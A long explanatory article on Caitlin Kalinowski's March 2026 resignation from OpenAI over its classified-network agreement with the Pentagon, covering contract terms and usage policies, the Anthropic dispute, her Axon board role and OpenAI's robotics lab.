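# Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement

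## The resignation in brief and the terms needed to follow it

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in the robotics division of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, resigned publicly on 7 March 2026 over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense. The agreement, reached on 27 February, allows the department to run OpenAI's models on classified networks. In posts on X and LinkedIn, Kalinowski named two matters that "deserved more deliberation than they got". The first was surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, meaning without a court's approval or review. The second was lethal autonomy without human authorization, meaning machines that kill without a person's approval. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security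 uses of AI" and made clear that the company would accept no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. The company added that it knew people had strong views on these issues and would keep discussing them with employees, government and civil society.

Kalinowski's title is in dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) called her head of robotics and consumer hardware, but OpenAI said in a statement published in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) that other people led both divisions. The customer in the agreement is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. "The Pentagon" is the usual shorthand for either name.

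A classified network is a computer network that the government keeps separate from the public internet and approves for secret information. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may use it. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its three million military, civilian and contractor staff. Those chatbots are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and clearance for "secret" and "top secret" data is much harder to get, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026).

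The work differs too. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists tasks such as summarizing policy documents and drafting procurement papers. Classified work can be much closer to combat. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, spread across the Pentagon through Palantir, a data-analytics company approved for classified operations, and were in use during the war against Iran.

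Secrecy also limits who can check what a model does. Reporters and outside researchers can test the public ChatGPT, but only people with security clearances can examine a model on a classified network, and the law restricts what they may tell anyone else. OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to assign its own cleared engineers and safety researchers to the work.

### Policies, contract terms and safeguards

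If an official wants an AI model to compile a file on one American citizen's movements and the company that makes the model objects, the company's options depend on where it has put its objection.

The company may have put the ban in a usage policy, the published list of what customers may and may not do with a product. In that case the official has broken the company's rules, and the company can close the account if it finds out. But the company can rewrite the policy at any time without asking or telling anyone.

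A contract term binds both sides, and ordinarily neither can change it without the other's consent. OpenAI has said that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms. But the two sides may read a clause differently, and by the time OpenAI could terminate over a breach, the file would already exist.

Technical safeguards act on the request itself. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or they can run a classifier, a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks whatever it recognizes as forbidden. These safeguards work even if people disagree about what a contract clause means, but software can assess only the material it receives. A table of phone locations looks the same whether or not a court approved its collection, so a filter is poorly suited to enforcing a rule about judicial oversight.

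In practice these methods overlap. When OpenAI announced its first large Pentagon contract in 2025, it said that every use would have to be consistent with its usage policies, which gave a document that OpenAI controls some weight in a government deal. Customers can also bargain over safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, obtained records of that contract through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They showed that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase was not in the final signed version, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon had still asked for fewer refusals, which are the visible part of a safeguard.

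OpenAI argued that its February 2026 agreement had an advantage because OpenAI had contract terms and a "safety stack", while other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. "Safety stack" is OpenAI's name for the model training, filters and monitoring it uses with a deployed model.

Much of the dispute is about the phrase "all lawful purposes". A contract with those words lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, unless another clause forbids it. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy phone-location records from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, without a judge's approval, then under "all lawful purposes" alone it could use the model to work out who went where, even if the model's maker objected. OpenAI and the Pentagon added language about purchased data of this kind on 2 March, three days after the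 original agreement.

A red line is a use of its technology that a company says it will not permit, even if the law does. One of OpenAI's is that its models must not direct autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, such as a drone that picks out and attacks a vehicle on its own. A red line constrains a customer only to the extent that a policy, a contract term or a safeguard puts it into effect, and small differences of wording matter. In its statement of 28 February, OpenAI ruled out "mass domestic surveillance", but it left out the word "mass" in its reply to Kalinowski a week later, after the amendment. The change matters for cases such as a file on one citizen, which would be domestic surveillance but hardly mass surveillance.

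Red lines and "all lawful purposes" are in tension. According to Michigan Public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon needed the flexibility to use commercial AI in all lawful operations. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the use of the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed a contract that contains the phrase "all lawful purposes" and maintained that its red lines still apply.

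### OpenAI's military work before 2026

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without an announcement, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the second prohibition was gone. The new version still prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, and later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

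Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly prohibited military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. She thought this was a large difference because much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Her objection applies almost unchanged to the phrase "all lawful purposes" two years later.

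It is less clear how much effect the old ban had. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. The deletion probably mattered most for what the company could now do openly. Reports of software projects for the Pentagon appeared within a week, as Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) recounted that October.

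In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined OpenAI's board. He had led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic surveillance abroad. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a matter of cybersecurity, emphasizing the need to protect its training computers and model weights, and he joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. The appointment did not commit OpenAI to any military sales, but it gave a former head of the NSA a role in overseeing the company. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under the new agreement.

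OpenAI moved closer to weapons work on 4 December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence contractor that builds military hardware and software. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that US forces could detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The press release, which appeared in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described the aim as protecting US and allied personnel from unmanned drones and other aerial devices. Shooting down a machine is easier to reconcile with a policy against injuring people than most military tasks are, but the word "respond" leaves open how much of the decision to fire would be made by a person. Kalinowski had joined OpenAI the month before, after it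 had dropped its general ban on military work but before it had announced a partner in the arms business.

OpenAI's first large contract with the Pentagon itself followed on 16 June 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) valued it at $200 million and described its purpose as prototyping advanced AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) gave milder examples: health care for service members and their families, the handling of acquisition data, and cyber defence. The descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not have learned that the contract covered warfighting.

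The $200 million is a ceiling, of which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, about one per cent, at signing. The deal was an "other transaction agreement", which agencies use to try out new technology outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was in charge of it. The notice gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, but contract data from HigherGov show a later extension to June 2027.

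Some press reports confuse this contract with the February 2026 agreement. For example, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* reported that she left over governance failures in a "$200M Pentagon contract". She resigned over the later agreement, which covers deployment on classified networks and for which OpenAI's public statement gave no price. The 2025 contract pays for prototypes and has continued alongside the later agreement. ChatGPT's deployment on GenAI.mil is another separate arrangement, for unclassified work, which OpenAI announced less than three weeks before the classified agreement. Anthropic's dealings are easy to confuse in the same way, because its work through Palantir was separate from its own $200 million pilot with the Pentagon.

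### Main events, July 2025 to November 2026

- 14 July 2025: CDAO (2025) announces contract awards to leading US AI companies. Anthropic, Google and xAI now have contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's.
- December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, at first with Google's Gemini as its only chatbot.
- 9 February 2026: OpenAI announces a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil.
- 27 February 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon fail to agree on terms for continued military use of Anthropic's models, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported. OpenAI reaches its classified agreement the same day.
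- 28 February 2026: OpenAI publishes its red lines and extracts from the contract.
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI announces an amendment against intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, a legal term that chiefly covers citizens and lawful permanent residents.
- 7 March 2026: Kalinowski resigns.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT goes live for unclassified military work after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.
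- 8 September 2026: Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- 2 November 2026: OpenAI announces that it has hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army secretary two months before, to advise on national security. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, places the hire in a longer turn towards defence.
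- 26 November 2026: Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a former Pentagon official is in charge of the company's restrictions on military use.

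## Kalinowski's career and OpenAI's robotics programme before March 2026

Kalinowski is a mechanical engineer who spent about twenty years designing computers, headsets and glasses before joining OpenAI. She left Stanford University after three years to join OQO, a San Francisco company that made pocket-sized Windows computers, where she worked on the model 02. She then moved to Apple and finished her degree in 2007 while working there half-time.

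The best dated record of Kalinowski's later career is in the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Axon, a police equipment maker whose board she sits on. It lists her at Apple from October 2005 to January 2013. She was a technical lead on the Mac Pro desktop and the MacBook Air, and was on the team behind the first unibody MacBook Pro, a laptop whose case Apple cut from a single block of aluminium. Press accounts, including Goldman's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (2026), usually say she spent "nearly six years" at Apple, but Axon's dates make it more than seven. The shorter figure may leave out the time before 2007, when she was also a student.

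Facebook, now Meta, hired Kalinowski in February 2013, a year before it bought the headset maker Oculus. Her team's products included the Oculus headsets and Facebook Bluetooth Beacons, small transmitters for shops, according to Rivers (2019). Headsets took up most of her first job at the company, but the "more than nine years" that newspapers say she spent on virtual reality is the length of the whole job. She worked on the Rift, which plugs into a computer, and the Go and the Quest, which do not need one.

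In March 2022 she took over the team building Meta's augmented-reality glasses, which lay computer images over the wearer's view. The project was code-named Nazare and later renamed Orion. When Meta showed a prototype in September 2024, it called the glasses the most advanced of their kind ever made. Kalinowski had left Meta that July, and she started at OpenAI in November.

### The seat on Axon's board

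Axon announced in August 2019 that Kalinowski had joined its board. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, wanted her help with virtual-reality training for police. She told Critical Comms that she hoped to improve officer training and "the outcomes of encounters between law enforcement and communities".

She has been a director ever since, including throughout her time at OpenAI. Shareholders re-elected her on 28 May 2026, less than three months after she resigned from OpenAI, by 60.2 million votes to 0.9 million, according to Axon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). She chairs the board's Enterprise Risk and Compliance Committee. Her predecessor as chair stepped down in August 2025, so Kalinowski probably took over while working for OpenAI.

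Axon was called Taser until 2017, after its weapon that fires electrified darts to incapacitate a person. It still sells Tasers, along with body cameras, in-car cameras, licence-plate readers, drones, equipment for stopping drones, and software that police use to store video evidence. Its revenue in 2025 was $2.8 billion. Axon's Fusus product lets police watch live video from a network of more than 300,000 cameras in the places they patrol. Most of Axon's customers are police forces, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that they also included the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

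Her resignation is therefore hard to read as a refusal to work with the armed forces or the police. For more than six years she had helped oversee a company that sold to both, and she stayed there after leaving OpenAI.

The seat is harder to reconcile with her concern about surveillance. In much of the United States, police can search licence-plate records, which show where people have driven, without a warrant. Hawley (2026), the Republican senator who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, wrote to Smith on 2 September that he was investigating how Axon collects, keeps and shares data from its AI cameras. He complained that Axon and its competitors were building camera networks that "intrude on the privacy of all Americans". A critic could fairly ask Kalinowski why a court's approval matters for the Pentagon and not for Axon's customers. She could answer that a local police force with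 cameras on public roads has less power than a military that can combine many kinds of data about the whole population, but that is a difference of degree.

### The armed-drone resignations of 2022

Kalinowski had been an Axon director for almost three years when the company had its own dispute about surveillance, weapons and haste. On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing a drone armed with a Taser. He wanted to install such drones in schools and other public places to disable attackers within seconds.

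Axon's AI Ethics Board, a panel of twelve outside advisers, had not been asked about drones in schools. It had spent more than a year considering a much narrower idea, a trial in which police would use an armed drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. A few weeks before Smith's announcement, the board had voted 8–4 against the trial.

Nine of the twelve resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the constant camera surveillance that would activate the drones and wrote that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had accepted that their role was only advisory, but they could not accept the company "rushing ahead" in this way. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, was working on policy research at OpenAI at the time.

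Axon said the same day that it was halting the project, Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. Under the plan, a human operator would have decided when to fire, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, so the weapon would not have been autonomous in the sense that matters for the Pentagon agreement. Even so, the former advisers recommended in a January 2023 report that a human should always decide whether to use force from a drone.

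The halt did not last. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon give up armed drones altogether, and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that drones and better Tasers together might prevent up to 72 per cent of fatal police shootings, but it would not share the analysis behind the figure with The Markup. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles.

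The ethics panel could only advise, whereas the board of directors could have stopped the project or replaced the chief executive. There is no public record of what the directors did. The published accounts follow Smith and the advisers, and none mentions a vote or a public objection by any director, including Kalinowski. Few, if any, directors left in protest, since seven people who were on the board in June 2022, Kalinowski among them, were still there in April 2026.

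Kalinowski complained in 2026 that OpenAI had announced something important before the people who were supposed to think it through had finished. Axon's advisers had made a similar complaint about that company in 2022, when she was among the people they were complaining to. Nothing published connects the two complaints. She may have argued against the drones in private, or supported them.

### OpenAI's first robotics team and the second

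OpenAI had already abandoned robotics once when it hired Kalinowski. Its early team worked on Dactyl, a system that controlled a human-like robot hand, and in 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube on its own. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, the team trained Dactyl in a computer simulation, where a program could try a movement, score the result and try again far more often than a real hand could before wearing out.

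Simulations never reproduce friction or weight exactly, so a controller that works in simulation often fails on a real robot. The team addressed this with "automatic domain randomization", in which software kept changing the simulated world, for instance by making the cube larger or more slippery, and widened the range of changes as the controller improved. A controller that can handle thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations has a good chance of working on a real robot.

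OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. A spokesperson said at the time that the company would "refocus the team on other projects", according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. Some accounts date the closure to 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, confirmed it. He blamed a lack of data. Language models can learn from the enormous amount of text people have already written, but there was no comparable store of robot movements. The company focused on text, which led to ChatGPT.

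OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor and partner. Its start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment in the Norwegian company 1X in 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI took part in a $675 million funding round for Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, and agreed to develop AI models for its machines (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*). Thirteen days after the agreement, Figure showed a robot that could hold a conversation while it worked.

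Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company could not outsource its AI any more than its hardware, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. By then OpenAI was rebuilding its own team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the restart to 2024, the year Kalinowski arrived. OpenAI first advertised jobs for the team in January 2025 and opened a laboratory in San Francisco in February. The new programme was therefore only a few months old when OpenAI lost the partner that had supplied the robot bodies, and its own hardware became much more important.

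The laboratory shared a building with OpenAI's finance staff. By January 2026 it had grown to more than four times its original size and had about 100 data collectors, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). Gizmochina reported that it ran day and night and that at least a dozen robotics engineers also worked there. The collectors steered robot arms through household jobs such as putting a rubber duck in a cup, loading bread into a toaster and folding clothes. They used GELLO, a controller designed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It is a small 3D-printed copy of the arm that costs less than $300 to make. When the operator bends one of its joints, the same joint of the real arm bends.

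### How the recordings train a robot

While the operator loads the toaster, a computer records the robot's camera images, the angles of the arm's joints and the movement the operator commands. It does this many times a second, so one attempt yields hundreds of pairs, each matching a situation with the operator's action.

The standard way to use such pairs is imitation learning. A language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it; a robot model learns by predicting the operator's next movement from the images and joint angles. In the simplest version, engineers adjust the model to make this sum as small as possible:

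Σₜ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at moment t, aₜ is the movement the operator made, and π(oₜ) is the movement the model would have made. If the sum is small, the model moves much as the operator did. Engineers can also give the model a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", so that one model can learn many tasks.

The weak point is that mistakes can compound. If the arm drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera shows a scene that no operator ever produced, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and the arm drifts further. The main remedy is more recordings, with different bread, toasters and light, including some in which operators deliberately show how to recover from errors. That is why a company would pay 100 people to make toast around the clock. The first team had closed for lack of such data, and the laboratory was an attempt to produce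 it.

Collecting data in this way is as much a matter of running a workforce as of research. In a job advertisement, OpenAI's *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, the company sought someone to run a system made up of robot stations, buildings and "a large managed workforce". The research had a different emphasis. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, its video generator, which needs some grasp of how objects move in order to produce a realistic film. (They later changed their minds, and OpenAI broke up the separate robotics team in November 2026.)

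The laboratory's long-term aim was to build a humanoid robot, but people familiar with the laboratory told reporters that robotics was exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission. Reports on the laboratory mention only household tasks, and the Pentagon agreement did not involve its robot arms.

### What her job was

News reports in November 2024 said that OpenAI was hiring Kalinowski to lead robotics and consumer hardware, and Reuters later called her the head of both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) described her as the company's most senior hardware executive and credited her with building its programme in physical AI, or AI that senses and acts in the physical world.

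Goldman's article, published the day Kalinowski resigned, described a smaller job in which she led the hardware and robotics operations teams. It said OpenAI had hired her to work under Aditya Ramesh, a vice president of research. According to Cross's *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (2026), Ramesh was the engineer behind the image generator DALL-E and had contributed to Sora. The next morning, Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) carried a correction of her title from "head of robotics" to "robotics hardware lead". OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace her.

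According to OpenAI's statement in The Decoder on 9 March, Kalinowski was responsible for "hardware and operational topics" within the Robotics Division. She was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder led a separate one for consumer hardware.

OpenAI's statement alone would be weak evidence, because the company had an obvious interest in making a critic look less important, but Goldman had described the same reporting line two days earlier. Kalinowski's formal title, member of technical staff, is also consistent with it. Michigan Public gave that title, and so did Axon in April, in the kind of biography that companies normally check with the director concerned. OpenAI gives the title to technical employees of very different seniority, so it doesn't show whether she ran a team.

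When she left, she most likely led hardware and operations in the robotics division, under Ramesh, and did not run consumer hardware. Her remit may have been wider at first, since OpenAI's statement does not describe how the job changed after November 2024. Despite the smaller title, her part in the robotics work may still have been substantial. "Operational topics" would naturally include a laboratory with 100 data collectors, and according to the notes to a podcast interview with her, reposted in xskill's *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, she helped build the robotics and hardware teams "from scratch".

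The title matters more for what she could have known about the Pentagon talks. If Reuters was right, she ran two parts of the company, and readers could reasonably assume that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would tell her about a major military agreement before he signed it. If Goldman, Engadget and OpenAI were right, she had at least one manager between her and the top, and her responsibilities gave nobody an obvious reason to consult her about software for classified networks. In that case, she could easily have learned of the agreement when most other employees did.

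Even the more senior title would not show that she was involved in the negotiations. No published account says that she took part in them, saw the contract before OpenAI signed it or advised anyone on its terms, and her public posts do not claim that she did. She wrote that the issues had deserved more deliberation "than they got", which might suggest some knowledge of the internal discussions, but Altman had publicly called the deal "definitely rushed", so she could have reached the same view without that knowledge. Her word carries weight because she was a senior employee who knew the company and gave up her job, but it is not first-hand evidence of how OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their terms.

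## How OpenAI came to sign with the Pentagon in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only commercial AI model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its use there began in June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Anthropic did not get its own contract with the Pentagon, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, until July 2025, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) treats that contract as the one that brought Claude onto classified networks.

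According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit against the Pentagon, the company's usage policy for Claude, with an addendum for government customers, ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon did not object at first, according to the brief, and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those conditions were in force.

The disagreement began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil and the Pentagon first asked to use the model for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth made the request a general rule, telling procurement staff in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic offered to relax its policy but wanted to keep two exceptions.

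### Anthropic's two refusals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly explained the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The first was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he worried about what is already legal at home, such as buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine huge numbers of them into a picture of any person's life. Amodei argued that if this was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up.

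His second refusal, of fully autonomous weapons, was less absolute than many reports suggested. He approved of the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and he wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defence. He objected that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that mistakes could kill American troops or civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the offer had not been accepted.

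The first refusal rested on a view about democracy, but the second rested on a view about engineering, which better models could change. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, also wrote that Amodei had not ruled out weapons without human oversight, in a post that The Decoder summarized in *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful purposes"

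Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. In the post that ended the talks, he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose (reproduced in Nguyen, 2026, *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, added that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military," he told CBS News. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, asked Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies whether the Pentagon's position was normal. McGinn said contractors don't usually tell the department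 how to use what they sell, because the two sides would have to negotiate uses for every contract. He also said AI is new and largely untested.

Michael also had a more practical worry. In early January, US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether its model had been used. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael worried that a safeguard or refusal would stop Claude from working during the next such raid, with troops exposed and no other supplier to turn to (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

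Part of Michael's fear was unfounded, because nobody at Anthropic could have switched Claude off in the middle of a raid. Anthropic told the court that once the model was running on a partner's classified platform, the company had no access to it, could not see how the military used it and could not enforce the usage policy. But a model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs, so it was reasonable for Michael to worry that Claude might refuse a request at a bad moment.

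The Pentagon's rejection of the exceptions is harder to explain if the law already forbade both uses, since a clause that repeats the law should not restrict the customer any further. Hegseth could answer that the principle mattered because a company that wins two exceptions may ask for a third. The last hours of the talks suggested another reason, that the Pentagon wanted to do something lawful that Anthropic would not accept.

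### From the ultimatum to the announcement

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon for less than an hour. He praised Claude and said he would love to work with Anthropic, but gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to accept the "all lawful uses" wording. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would stop contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize defence contracts. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

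The Pentagon was already looking for substitutes. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to put its model, Grok, on classified systems, but officials were unsure it could fully replace Claude. On the day of the ultimatum, Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had been speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google about classified work.

Altman and Michael spoke by phone on Wednesday 25 February. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," Michael told The New Yorker, in an interview that Hvylya relayed. Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, who interviewed a dozen people with knowledge of the negotiations, report in *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* that the two men drafted a rough framework within a day. OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for "all lawful purposes" and kept the right to put its own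 technical safeguards on them.

Amodei published his refusal on Thursday 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. Michael replied on X, calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex". That evening Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo adopting the same limits as Anthropic and saying he would look for a deal with the Pentagon that respected them.

According to The Atlantic, as reported by The Decoder, Anthropic learned on the morning of Friday 27 February that Hegseth's team would remove phrases in earlier drafts that the company regarded as loopholes, such as "as appropriate". But that same morning, Trump told Hegseth he had a post ready that would order the whole government to stop using Anthropic.

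Trump published the post at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour before the deadline. Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives at the time, and they kept negotiating. People on both sides thought they disagreed over only a few words, which concerned data that the government can buy. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying on foreign targets from within the United States. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

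Amodei had described this use the day before, and it was lawful. So Michael's assurance that the law already forbade mass domestic surveillance was true only if bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans does not count as surveillance.

Michael asked to speak to Amodei and was told that he was meeting with his executives and needed more time. The Pentagon already had the framework with OpenAI, so it could refuse to wait. At 5:14 p.m., thirteen minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

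At about 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone with Michael again, settling the last details of OpenAI's agreement. Altman announced it on X shortly afterwards, and Hegseth reposted the announcement.

### Settling the dates

OpenAI reached the agreement on 27 February 2026. Its statement, dated 28 February, begins "Yesterday we reached an agreement". News reports also appeared on the night of the 27th, including NTD's *OpenAI Reaches Deal With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models on Classified Network* (2026), which is timestamped 11:18 p.m. Eastern. It was already the 28th in Europe and Asia by then, which probably explains some of the confusion among outlets that give the later date.

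The signing date is less certain. On 3 March, after Altman had gone back to Michael to rework the contract, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the reworked deal had not been formally signed, so 27 February is best understood as the day the two sides agreed terms.

Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic in a post on 27 February, before his department had done the paperwork. The formal notice and the written determination behind it are both dated 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, hours after Michael had emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". It received the determination on 19 March.

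The formal version was also much narrower than the post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, not to everything a contractor does. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge, Lin (2026), blocked the measures before her on 26 March.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI published its reasons for signing on 28 February. The first was that the US military needs strong AI models because its potential adversaries are building AI into their systems. The company said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. Altman said on X that weekend that OpenAI had planned to do only unclassified work, and that Pentagon officials were "genuinely surprised" that it would consider classified work. He said nobody had threatened the company, according to Fox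 Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

OpenAI also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. As part of the deal, it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI laboratory the same terms and to try to resolve things with Anthropic. A week later, Michael told the *All-In* podcast that he wanted every supplier, on "the same exact terms", so that he would never again depend on one.

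Altman repeatedly opposed the designation of Anthropic. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that he told the Pentagon before and after the decision that it was wrong, and he said publicly that he hoped the department would reverse it. He called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). OpenAI gained from Anthropic's removal, so these statements went against its commercial interest, and there is no good reason to doubt that he meant them.

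The wish to calm things down explains the timing less well. Hegseth had announced the designation almost five hours before Altman and Michael finished their talks, so the deal came too late to prevent it. The talks may even have made the designation more likely, because without a substitute for Claude the Pentagon had a strong reason to give Anthropic another day, and OpenAI's framework weakened that reason. Altman could reply that the Pentagon would have found another supplier, since xAI had already agreed to its terms and Google was in talks.

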